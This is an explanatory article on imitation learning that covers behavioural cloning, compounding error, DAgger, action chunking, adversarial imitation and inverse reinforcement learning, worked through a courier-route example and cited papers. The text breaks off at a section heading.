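# Imitation Learning and Adversarial Imitation: Recovering Behaviour and Recovering Intent

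## Learning from demonstrations: what is copied and what might be inferred

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recorded examples of someone doing it. Nobody has to program the task step by step or state in advance what counts as doing it well. The person or machine in the recordings is the demonstrator (papers usually write "expert", though a demonstrator need not be highly skilled), and the system in training is the learner. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists ALVINN, a 1988 project at Carnegie Mellon University, among the early successes. Its neural network, with five hidden units, learned to steer a vehicle from camera images. AlphaGo, the program that beat a human Go master, started from a network trained on human play.

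Demonstrating a task is often easier than specifying it. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), gave the example of driving. A driver balances several goals at once, and it is hard to write down exactly how they trade off against one another.

A courier carries parcels from a depot to a clinic every morning. The direct road crosses a bridge, but on every recorded morning the courier takes a detour along the river road. A trainee rides along for a month and then takes over the deliveries. The trainee can repeat the route but may not know the reason for the detour. Perhaps the bridge jams at that hour, or has a weight limit. Perhaps the courier dislikes heights, or started taking the detour two years ago when the bridge was under repair and never stopped. The month of recordings is consistent with all of these explanations.

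*Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) explains that researchers who study animals distinguish imitation, which is copying what a demonstrator does, from emulation, which is pursuing the result the demonstrator gets. In one experiment it describes, chimpanzees watched a person use a tool to get a reward out of a puzzle box. When the box was opaque, so that the chimpanzees could not see which tool movements helped release the reward, they reproduced all the actions they had seen. This is reasonable for an observer who can't tell the useful steps from the unnecessary ones, and a system that learns from demonstrations is in much the same position.

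In machine learning, "imitation learning" covers both copying a demonstrator's behaviour and inferring the intent behind it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) separates methods that learn "how" a demonstrator solves a task from methods that infer "why" the demonstrator behaves that way.

### The courier's morning in symbols

A state describes the situation at one moment, and an action is something the courier or the trainee can do in that state. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. A reward function $r(s,a)$ scores each pair of state and action, with higher numbers for better pairs. An episode is one run through the task, here a morning's delivery. The horizon, $H$, is the number of steps in an episode, and a trajectory is the sequence of all states and actions in an episode.

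A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the courier reached that state. In imitation learning, the learner has recordings instead of a reward function.

We can model the delivery with three states: the depot, the river road and the bridge. At the depot there are two actions, one for each road. On either road the only action is to drive on, which ends the episode, so $H = 2$.

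A good deal of the theory rests on one quantity, the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, define it for episodes that never end. For a short episode the sum simply stops at the last step:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

Here $P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later steps count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the courier and a trainee who crosses the bridge one morning in five come out like this:

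| State and action | Courier | Trainee |
|---|---|---|
| Depot, take the river road | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Depot, take the bridge | 0 | 0.20 |
| River road, drive on | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Bridge, drive on | 0 | 0.18 |

Each column adds up to 1.9. Dividing the entries by that total turns them into probabilities. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) describes these normalised values as the probability of encountering each state-action pair while following the policy.

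The table is useful because we can compute expected total reward from it by multiplying each entry by the reward for that pair and adding the results. Suppose the river road takes 16 minutes, the bridge takes 20 at rush hour, and the reward is minus the number of minutes. The courier scores 0.9 × (−16) = −14.4. The trainee scores 0.72 × (−16) + 0.18 × (−20) = −15.12, which is 0.72 worse.

We can also recover the policy from the table. Dividing the trainee's 0.80 by the depot total of 1.00 gives the 80 per cent chance of taking the river road. Ho and Ermon state this as a one-to-one correspondence between policies and occupancy measures. But the division fails in a state the policy never reaches. If drivers had a choice to make on the bridge, the courier's column would give zero over zero there, and observing more mornings like these would never change that.

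### How far apart two behaviours are

The usual yardstick is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the outcomes that one distribution, $P$, produces and averages the logarithm of how much likelier they are under $P$ than under another distribution, $Q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. Suppose the courier always takes the river road from the depot, and the trainee takes it 80 per cent of the time. If $P$ is the courier's distribution and $Q$ is the trainee's, then $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \ln(1/0.8)$, or about 0.22. But $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ is infinite, because the trainee sometimes makes a choice that has probability zero under the courier's policy.

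The order in which the demonstrator and the learner appear in the divergence matters a great deal in training. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) point out in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* that when the demonstrator comes first, the divergence is infinite if the learner never does something that the demonstrator sometimes does, but odd extra behaviour by the learner is not explicitly penalised.

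The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids the infinities by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

It gives the same value in either order and never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69. For the courier and the trainee it is roughly 0.07. A trainee who always took the bridge would reach the maximum, since the two would then have no behaviour in common. (Some papers, Ke and colleagues' among them, leave out the halves, which doubles every value.)

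### Four meanings of "recovering" the demonstrator

Papers on imitation learning speak freely of recovering the expert, or the expert's policy. At least four different achievements go by that name.

The most modest aim is to choose the same actions as the demonstrator in the states the demonstrator visited. For the trainee, this means turning onto the river road at the depot. This aim doesn't restrict what the trainee would do anywhere else.

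Producing the same distribution of whole trajectories is a stricter standard, and Ke and colleagues argue that it is the one people care about. If the learner's action probabilities are exactly right wherever the demonstrator goes, its trajectories will be right too, because it never leaves those states. This guarantee fails once the learner makes small errors. A trainee who turns onto the bridge one morning in a hundred is 99 per cent accurate at the depot, but that morning he is driving along a road that appears nowhere in the recordings. A score computed only on the courier's states misses whatever happens there. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Of Moments and Matching* that comparing the states each policy reaches can reveal differences that comparing action choices cannot.

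Whole trajectories are hard to compare because the number of possible ones grows exponentially with the horizon. Methods often compare occupancy measures (average state-action distributions) instead, which loses some information. Suppose the courier makes two runs a day and always uses each of the two roads once, in random order, while the trainee tosses a coin to choose a road before each run. Their occupancy measures are identical, so the divergence between them is zero, but the trainee drives the same road twice on half of all days and the courier never does. This fits a theorem of Ke and colleagues that the divergence between average state-action distributions can be smaller than the divergence between trajectories but never larger.

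A different aim is to do as well as the demonstrator, judged by the demonstrator's own reward function. Swamy and colleagues call the shortfall the imitation gap, $J(\pi_E) - J(\pi)$, where $J$ is expected total reward, $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy and $\pi$ is the learner's. In the delivery example, the gap was 0.72. The learner doesn't know the true reward function, but it can try to match the demonstrator's expected total reward under every function in some class. If it succeeds and the class contains the true function, the gap closes.

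How closely the learner must match the demonstrator depends on the class of rewards. If the reward could be anything up to some maximum size, the learner has to match the whole occupancy measure; *Provably Efficient Third-Person Imitation from Offline Observation* (2020) shows that the worst-case performance gap over all such rewards is another way of writing the distance between the learner's and demonstrator's measures. If the courier cares only about some weighted mix of minutes and tolls, the trainee need only match the courier's average minutes and tolls. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that when such averages agree to within $\epsilon$ and the vector of weights has length at most 1, performance also agrees to within $\epsilon$. The guarantee holds even when the learner infers the wrong weights, so it can perform as well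 as the demonstrator without correctly identifying what the demonstrator values.

The most ambitious aim is to find a reward function that still leads to the right behaviour when circumstances change. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly. A robot that copies the demonstrator's turns can fail at an intersection the demonstrator never visited, but one that has learned to prefer roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can plan a sensible route through streets it has no recordings of.

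Suppose the courier cares only about time, but the trainee concludes that the courier likes the river road. Formally, the trainee adopts a reward of 1 for each trip along the river and 0 for each trip over the bridge. While the bridge takes 20 minutes and the river road 16, the river road is the better choice under both rewards. The trainee's actions, trajectories and occupancy measure therefore match the courier's, so the two perform equally well on the courier's true reward and on any other reward over those states and actions. Then the town widens the bridge, and the crossing drops to 10 minutes. The courier would switch to the bridge the next day, but the trainee keeps taking the river road and spends six minutes longer on the trip each morning. A trainee who had only memorised the route would do the same.

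One recording of the courier driving over the empty bridge on a public holiday would have prevented this by ruling out the trainee's theory, which more recordings of ordinary weekdays could not have done.

### Intent as a reward function, and what that leaves out

Intent here means what the demonstrator was trying to bring about, rather than what they did. Researchers nearly always represent it as a reward function. This choice goes back at least to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). In the delivery example, the policy is a list of turns that becomes useless when the road layout changes, while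 the much shorter reward "minimise minutes" works on any map.

MacGlashan and Littman note in *Between Imitation and Intention Learning* that inferring the intention behind a demonstration gives good behaviour in novel states but requires the learner to plan, which can take a lot of computation in a complex task, whereas running a copied policy takes little. Models of intention also typically require some prior knowledge about the task to identify the intention behind a given behaviour, because there are often many ways to solve the same task, according to *A Bayesian Approach to Policy Recognition and State Representation Learning* (2016).

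A reward function only approximates a driver's reasons, and several ordinary reasons for taking the river road fit it badly. One is the bridge's weight limit. A learner can approximate this prohibition with a penalty equivalent to, say, 30 minutes of driving, but a planner using that reward will send the overweight van across the bridge when the river road is 31 minutes slower. If the council later strengthens the bridge and lifts the limit, the planner will still avoid the bridge unless it saves more than 30 minutes, because the penalty remains in the reward.

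Habit causes another problem. If the detour is left over from old repair works, the courier gains nothing from it now, yet a method that assumes purposeful behaviour will assign some value to the river road to explain the choice. Osa and colleagues warn that recordings include unnecessary motions which a learner should not imitate. But identifying those motions requires some idea of the demonstrator's purpose, which is what the learner is meant to infer.

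Goals can also change. If the courier drove for speed until June and for fuel economy after that, a single reward function fitted to the whole year would mix the two goals and describe the courier accurately in neither period. A modeller can fix some of these cases by adding variables such as the month or the van's weight to the state, but only after suspecting that they matter.

What an observer can infer also depends on whether the demonstrator knew that somebody was learning. In two experiments, Ho, Littman and colleagues (*Showing versus doing*, 2016) found that people systematically change their behaviour when they are teaching a task instead of just performing it. A courier with a trainee in the passenger seat might drive right up to the weight-limit sign before turning off. This would waste time on the delivery but help the trainee learn about the limit. A learner that took it for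 ordinary driving would draw the wrong conclusion.

Imitation learning methods fall into a few families. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action from the demonstrator's state. Interactive methods, of which DAgger is the best known, query the demonstrator again during training. Adversarial imitation trains the learner against a classifier that is trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's. Inverse reinforcement learning first infers a reward function, then derives behaviour from it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis add a growing group they call implicit imitation, in which the recordings show the demonstrator's states but not the actions that led to them.

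## Behavioural cloning and compounding error

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as supervised prediction. Its classic early example is ALVINN, the Carnegie Mellon driving network. Only the second of ALVINN's two training schemes taught it to imitate a person.

The first version, which Pomerleau described in *ALVINN* (1988), learned from 1,200 artificial road images, each paired with the correct steering direction. The network took in a 30 × 32 pixel camera image and a coarser range-finder image, processed them with 29 hidden units and produced an activation for each of 45 steering directions. After 40 passes through the training images, it came within two units of the correct direction about 90 per cent of the time on new artificial roads. It also drove a converted Chevrolet van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second.

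Three years later, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), Pomerleau trained the network while a person drove the van. The network, now reduced to five hidden units, received the camera image as input and the driver's current steering direction as the target. After about five minutes of training at 4 miles per hour, it could drive the same road, including stretches it had not seen, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

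A good driver keeps to the centre of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of returning there after drifting away. Pomerleau had warned about this in 1988, and the 1991 remedy was to create the missing examples in software. The software shifted each camera image seven steps to the left and seven to the right, 25 centimetres at a time, and adjusted the steering direction to match. Each recorded image therefore yielded fifteen training examples: the original and fourteen simulated views from either side of the van's actual position.

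### The loss

The general recipe has changed little since. Record $n$ episodes of $H$ steps each and split them into pairs of state and action. Choose a class of policies $\Pi$, for instance every policy that a particular neural network can express with some setting of its weights. Then search $\Pi$ for the policy that best predicts the recorded actions. When the actions are distinct options, the simplest score is the share of recorded steps on which the policy picks a different action:

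$$\hat L(\pi) = \frac{1}{nH}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbf{1}\{\pi(s_t^i) \neq a_t^i\}$$

This score moves in jumps, which makes it hard to minimise by small adjustments to the weights. Most practitioners use the logarithmic loss, or log loss, instead:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\ln\frac{1}{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}$$

For the courier's trainee, the average loss per recorded morning is 0.22, the KL divergence given in the previous section. Language models train on the same loss, with the next piece of text as the action. When the actions are steering angles or motor torques, a common loss is the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions.

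Behavioural cloning is appealing largely because training needs no reward function, simulator or further help from the demonstrator. But a policy with a low loss may still respond to the wrong features of the state (a later section covers this problem). The loss also does not measure errors in states the demonstrator never visited.

### How 1 per cent becomes 37 steps

Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, and every step on the road earns one point. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal version of the standard argument, which goes back to Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell in 2010. For the first error to fall on step $t$, the learner must get $t-1$ steps right and then one wrong, which has probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. If it never finds its way back, it loses that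 step and all the later ones, $H-t+1$ in total. The expected loss is therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \;\le\; \epsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}$$

The right-hand side grows with the square of the horizon. (The loss itself can never exceed $H$, since there are only $H$ points to lose.)

With a 1 per cent error rate and 100 steps, the expected loss is about 37 steps. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the expected loss would be 100 × 0.01 = 1 step.

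| Error rate per step | Horizon | Expected loss if the learner never recovers | Expected loss if each error costs one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37.2 | 1 |
| 1% | 200 | 114.3 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |

The quadratic growth is clearest in the last two rows, where doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the loss. At a 1 per cent error rate, the growth is already slowing because most episodes contain an error.

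This is compounding error, and Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no method can avoid it in one basic setting. They considered problems with $H$ time steps and a finite number of states, $|\mathcal{S}|$, in which the demonstrator may follow a different rule at each step. No method working from $N$ demonstrations can guarantee an expected loss below the order of $|\mathcal{S}|H^2/N$, and cloning achieves that order when the demonstrator is deterministic. The learner has to guess in any state missing from the demonstrations, because it has no data on what the demonstrator would do there or where any action leads.

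### Asking the demonstrator again

DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, collects the missing examples of how to recover from the learner's mistakes. The learner runs its current policy, and the demonstrator supplies the action they would have taken in each state the learner reaches. These state-action pairs join the training data, the learner retrains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats.

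How much this helps depends on how costly a single mistake is. Let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ and then handing control to the demonstrator for the rest of the episode. A standard identity splits the learner's shortfall into one term per step:

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,Q_t(s_t,\pi_E(s_t)) - Q_t(s_t,a_t)\,\big]$$

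The average is over states that the learner reaches, so the useful corrections are the ones made in those states. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) call the largest value the bracket can take the recoverability parameter, $\mu$. If the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states it reaches, its expected loss is at most $\mu\epsilon H$.

On a wide, empty road, a competent driver can correct a bad turn almost immediately, so $\mu$ is about one step, and the 1 per cent learner loses at most one step in 100. On a mountain road with no barrier, one bad turn loses the rest of the trip, so $\mu$ is close to $H$ and the bound is again quadratic in $H$. DAgger's bound is therefore consistent with the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues, which holds even for a learner that may query the demonstrator throughout training, because their worst case is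 one in which mistakes are permanent.

DAgger also needs a demonstrator to stay available during training, which can be expensive or impossible. Adversarial imitation, the subject of the next section, replaces the demonstrator's corrections with practice in the environment.

### When the horizon drops out

For more than a decade the accepted picture was that cloning pays for the square of the horizon, while interactive methods can pay for the horizon itself. Foster and colleagues showed that the gap is often much smaller. For a deterministic demonstrator, cloning with the log loss satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

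$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy, $R$ is the most reward an episode can yield, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The horizon does not appear in the formula.

The 37-step calculation is correct, but it assumes that errors occur independently at each step, so that 63 per cent of episodes contain at least one. A learner that behaves perfectly in 99 episodes out of 100 and gets every step wrong in the other also has an error rate of 1 per cent per step. Its expected loss is 1 step rather than 37, even if it receives no reward in the bad episode.

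The older analysis combined two worst cases that cannot occur together. In the first, the error rate per step does not fall as episodes get longer, which happens when errors are concentrated in a few bad episodes. In the second, each error ruins an episode that was otherwise going well, which requires errors to be spread across episodes.

Foster and colleagues' proof avoids this by counting episodes instead of steps. The learner and the demonstrator pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever is in control. The expected loss is at most $R$ times that chance. Summed over an episode, the log loss measures how probable the policy makes the whole sequence of recorded actions. Minimising it therefore fits the distribution of entire trajectories, and the chance of any disagreement falls in proportion to $1/n$.

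The theorem requires the policy class to contain the demonstrator's policy. If it doesn't, some error remains no matter how much data the learner has, and that error can be multiplied by the horizon, depending on how the mismatch is measured.

The policy must also share its parameters across time steps, as a single neural network does when it handles every step of an episode. A policy with a separate rule for each step has many more possible settings, so $\ln|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $H$ and the error bound depends on the horizon again. Rajaraman and colleagues studied this setting, so the two results agree, and DAgger can still beat cloning there if mistakes are recoverable. Nearly all practical systems share parameters, though, and for them Foster and colleagues proved that no interactive method can improve on log-loss cloning in general without further assumptions.

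Finally, the total reward must stay between 0 and $R$ regardless of the episode's length. If each step can earn up to one point, $R = H$ and the loss grows linearly with the horizon, which matches what DAgger achieves in favourable cases. Demonstrators who randomise are harder to copy. Under the same per-step reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow as $H^2$, even if the learner can query the demonstrator.

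To test the theory, Foster and colleagues cloned trained neural networks, giving each learner the same architecture as its demonstrator so that it could copy the demonstrator exactly. They scaled rewards so that the demonstrator averaged about 1 at every horizon. In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure that learns to walk, the learner's shortfall changed little as the horizon grew from 50 to 500 steps. In the Atari game Beamrider, the shortfall shrank slightly, perhaps because longer episodes contain more examples.

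The result was different in the language experiment, where a small transformer learned to close sequences of brackets in the correct order by copying another transformer. With the number of demonstrations fixed, its shortfall rose with sequence length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex demonstrator, and so a larger policy class. In support, they found that the size of the demonstrator's weights, a rough proxy for complexity, also grew with sequence length. This fits their theory, but it also shows that a formula without an explicit $H$ can still depend on $H$ through $|\Pi|$.

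### Continuous actions

A learner can exactly match actions that come from a finite list, such as pieces of text or joystick buttons, but the theoretical results are much less favourable for actions that can take any value in a range, such as a steering angle. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed control problems that look easy. The demonstrator is deterministic, and its policy is smooth, with no sudden changes in how it responds to the state. The system is also stable with or without the demonstrator in control, so the effect of a small disturbance dies away exponentially.

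Even so, any method that learns only from the recordings and returns a similarly simple policy will fail badly on some problem in the family. "Simple" means smooth and either deterministic or with the same random noise added in every state. When the policy runs, its error is at least on the order of $1.05^H$ times the error achievable on the demonstrator's own states, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, this factor is about 131. The theorem restricts the form of the policy, not how it is trained on the recordings, so it also covers inverse reinforcement learning without practice in the environment.

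The proof uses two systems, each with a demonstrator that stabilises it but would destabilise the other. The recordings look the same in both cases, so the learner cannot use them to determine which system it is controlling.

In a numerical version of the core construction, the state has two coordinates. The recordings show how the demonstrator handles disturbances in the second coordinate but never in the first. For a learner that copies the recordings, the one important number left to choose is the gain $a$, which sets how it reacts to an error in the first coordinate. Each step multiplies such an error by $1.4 + a$ in the first system and by $a - 0.9$ in the second.

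The first demonstrator uses $a = -1.4$ and the second uses $a = 0.9$, so each removes the error in its own system in a single step. In the wrong system, either choice multiplies the size of the error by 2.3 at every step. The best compromise, $a = -0.25$, gives multipliers of 1.15 and −1.15. The two multipliers always differ by 2.3, so no choice of $a$ can put both between −1 and 1. At 1.15 per step, an error of 0.001 grows past 1 within 50 steps.

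Both systems are stable without control, so taking no action would be safe. But the first is stable only because its two coordinates influence each other, and the demonstrator's recorded actions cancel part of that influence. A learner that copies those actions faithfully cancels it too. The initial error comes from another region of the state space, where the demonstrator's actions follow a curve that a finite set of recordings cannot determine exactly.

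This is consistent with the log-loss theorem, which relies on the learner choosing exactly the demonstrator's action with high probability. If the demonstrator steers at 12 degrees and the learner at 12.01, that counts as a mismatch. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which a learner can estimate a continuous policy to within about $1/n$ from $n$ perfect samples, yet its expected mismatch rate stays at 100 per cent. Foster and colleagues' bound then guarantees only that the learner cannot lose more than $R$, which is trivially true. Rounding the angles to a finite list makes exact matches possible again, but it introduces small errors that can also grow exponentially.

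These are worst cases. Foster and colleagues saw no such blow-up on Walker2d, which has continuous actions. On a system built using Simchowitz and colleagues' construction, however, the learned policies' error in operation rose during training while their loss on held-out demonstrations fell, so monitoring validation loss alone would not have revealed the problem. Over long runs, random control signals worked better than any of the learned policies.

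### Chunks, diffusion and disturbed demonstrations

In action chunking, the policy reads the state once, predicts the next several actions and carries them all out before reading the state again. In the two-system example, feedback makes errors grow, although control engineers normally want it as often as possible. An imperfect policy reacts to an error, makes it worse and then reacts to the larger error. During a chunk the policy doesn't react to errors, so they have time to shrink if the system is stable by itself.

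*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently long action chunks keep the total error within a constant factor of the error on the demonstrator's states, whatever the horizon. The proof assumes that the system is stable without feedback and that the policy is stable in the learner's own implicit model of the system. The chunks can be fairly short, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system's stability.

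In a simulated tool-hanging task, success rates rose sharply when the robot executed slightly longer chunks of actions. The gain came mainly from executing the actions without feedback, since predicting a long sequence but using only its first action helped much less. Robot arms often meet the stability condition because the policy outputs target positions and a fast low-level controller steers the arm towards them. Chunking performed very badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that has no such controller.

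A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it in stages into an action or a sequence of actions, so it can produce several distinct answers for the same state. This is usually wanted because demonstrators differ. ALVINN had a related difficulty in 1988, when its network could favour two very different directions at a fork and swing between them. A policy trained on squared error does worse, because it averages "left" and "right" and goes straight ahead.

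Simchowitz and colleagues argue that such policies may help even when the demonstrator has only one way of doing the task. They illustrate this with a one-dimensional system in which the learner doesn't know the sign of the system's response. A policy that chooses at random between the two possible corrections eliminates the error half the time and enlarges it the other half. The chance that any error survives $t$ steps is $2^{-t}$, so nearly every run ends without error, but in a few the error grows very large. In their simulations, which they regard as preliminary evidence, a diffusion policy did better than ordinary cloning on the hard system, and chunking improved it further. They also prove that errors still compound to some extent for a broad class of smooth randomised policies, though possibly much less.

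All of these changes leave the demonstrations as they are, but some systems require different data. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that when a system is unstable without control, there are problems where error grows exponentially for every method that learns only from the demonstrator's ordinary trajectories, however elaborate its policy. They also proved that plain cloning avoids this growth if the demonstrator's states are spread out enough around the usual path. Pomerleau's shifted images were an early way of getting that spread.

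A more general method, used by Zhang and colleagues, is to add random noise to some of the demonstrator's actions as the system executes them, while recording the actions the demonstrator intended. The learner therefore sees the correct response when the system is slightly off course. Recording the noisy actions instead ruined performance in their experiments. Keeping some episodes free of noise also helps, because noise shifts the average path away from the one the learner should follow. Under smoothness assumptions, and if the demonstrator keeps the system stable, the resulting error grows at most linearly with the horizon.

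### What interaction still buys

On HalfCheetah, cloning from disturbed demonstrations performed about as well as DAgger, although Zhang and colleagues collected all the data in a single batch and never observed the learner's mistakes. Together with the log-loss theorem, this result weakens the traditional case for querying the demonstrator during training. Some systems need recovery examples, but there can be easier ways to get them.

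A better reason to keep querying the demonstrator is that the learner may be unable to represent the demonstrator's behaviour. Suppose the courier chooses between two equally fast side streets according to what is on the radio. A trainee who clones the courier has to learn how the radio affects the choice, while a trainee who knows only how long each route takes could pick either street and do just as well. Foster and colleagues constructed a similar two-step problem in which the demonstrator's first action is very complicated to predict, but the second action, which can repair a bad first one, is simple. DAgger solves it in a few episodes, while offline methods that must pick a policy from the given class need a very large number of demonstrations.

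*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) developed this into a general method called OVI. It assumes that the learner can represent the demonstrator's value function, the $Q$ in the recoverability formula, but not necessarily the demonstrator's policy. For each step of the episode in turn, OVI visits states using the policy learned so far, queries the demonstrator for actions there, and looks for a policy that does about as well as the demonstrator under every candidate value function.

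They also proved that recordings alone cannot replace querying the demonstrator. Without stronger assumptions, the amount of data an offline learner needs grows with the complexity of the demonstrator's policy or with the number of states. A learner that matches only the demonstrator's total reward may earn it by visiting different states, and the recordings contain no information about those states.

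The number of queries in OVI's guarantee grows with the fifth power of the horizon, which is hardly practical, but the method did well with few queries in simulated control tasks. Given 10 rounds of queries, it outperformed DAgger, as well as cloning and an offline value-based method that each had 10 recorded trajectories. Its lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the demonstrator's, as is common in distillation, where developers train a small model to reproduce a larger one.

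### Cloning in present-day robots

Cloning from recorded demonstrations remains central to robot learning. Simchowitz and colleagues count imitation among the most popular ways to train autonomous robots, citing examples such as the large robot-control models RT-2 (2023) and π0 (2024). Foster and colleagues describe offline imitation as a dominant approach in practice and behavioural cloning as its most widely used method.

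Current systems, however, seldom use plain behavioural cloning. Zhang and colleagues report that its recent successes in continuous control came alongside action chunking, careful selection of demonstrations and generative policies such as diffusion models, and that these additions appear essential to strong performance. Adding noise to the demonstrator's actions is harder to transfer to real machines. Zhang and colleagues tested it in simulation, with trained networks as the demonstrators, and they caution that uniform random noise may be unsuitable for robots doing highly dexterous work.

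## Adversarial imitation: training against a discriminator

Adversarial imitation grew out of apprenticeship learning, which Abbeel and Ng proposed in 2004. The designer lists some features of a state, such as whether the car is in the right-hand lane or has just hit something. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of these features, $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the feature values and the weights $w$ are unknown.

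A policy's feature expectations are its discounted totals of each feature over an episode:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big]$$

The policy's expected total reward is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. A policy that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations therefore has the same expected total reward as the demonstrator for any weights $w$, as with the courier's minutes and tolls.

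To find such a policy, the algorithm starts from an arbitrary one and looks for the weights under which the demonstrator beats it by the widest margin. It then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights and adds that policy to a collection. In the next round, it looks for weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy in the collection. The algorithm stops when no weights give the demonstrator a margin above a small $\epsilon$.

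Suppose the courier takes the river road on three mornings out of four and the bridge on the other. If the two features count trips on each road and we ignore discounting, the courier's feature expectations are (0.75, 0.25). If the trainee starts by always taking the bridge, which gives (0, 1), the widest margin comes from rewarding river trips and penalising bridge trips. The best policy under those weights always takes the river road, which gives (1, 0). A trainee who then follows the river policy each morning with probability 0.75, and the bridge policy otherwise, matches the courier's feature expectations exactly. But those weights penalise bridge trips, so the courier's own trips over the bridge would count as mistakes.

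Abbeel and Ng got a similar result in a highway simulator. One of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, and the algorithm reproduced the character of all five. In one style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, crashing into any that were in the way. The learned controller also stayed in the middle lane and had collisions about as often (0.054 on their measure, against the driver's 0.060). But the learned reward weights included a small positive reward for collisions, although the driver had been indifferent to them. Abbeel and Ng caution that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

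The theory does guarantee performance close to the demonstrator's, and the number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states. But someone has to choose the features.

### A bonus for randomness

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it "explains" any demonstrator. Ordinary optimisation also gives no reason to mix two roads three to one. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey introduced in 2010, deals with both problems by adding a bonus for unpredictable behaviour:

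$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \ln\frac{1}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}\Big]$$

This is the policy's causal entropy. It is zero for a policy that never randomises and largest for one that chooses uniformly. "Causal" means that the uncertainty about each action takes account only of what has happened so far, not of later events. The method then solves

$$\min_r \Big[\max_\pi \big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + H(\pi)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r]\Big]$$

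where $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$. The inner maximum is the best score that any policy can reach under the reward $r$, including the bonus. The last term is what the demonstrator earns. The outer minimum picks the reward under which the demonstrator falls least far behind the best policy.

With the bonus, each reward has exactly one best policy, and it has a simple form:

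$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{\,Q(s,a) - V(s)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and behaving optimally afterwards, including bonuses, and $V(s)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Such a policy is called soft-optimal. For the courier's three-to-one mix, the river road must be worth $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, more than the bridge. Rewards of 1.10 and 0 would produce this mix, but so would 11.10 and 10, so the behaviour determines only the difference between the two rewards.

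### The reward as a price

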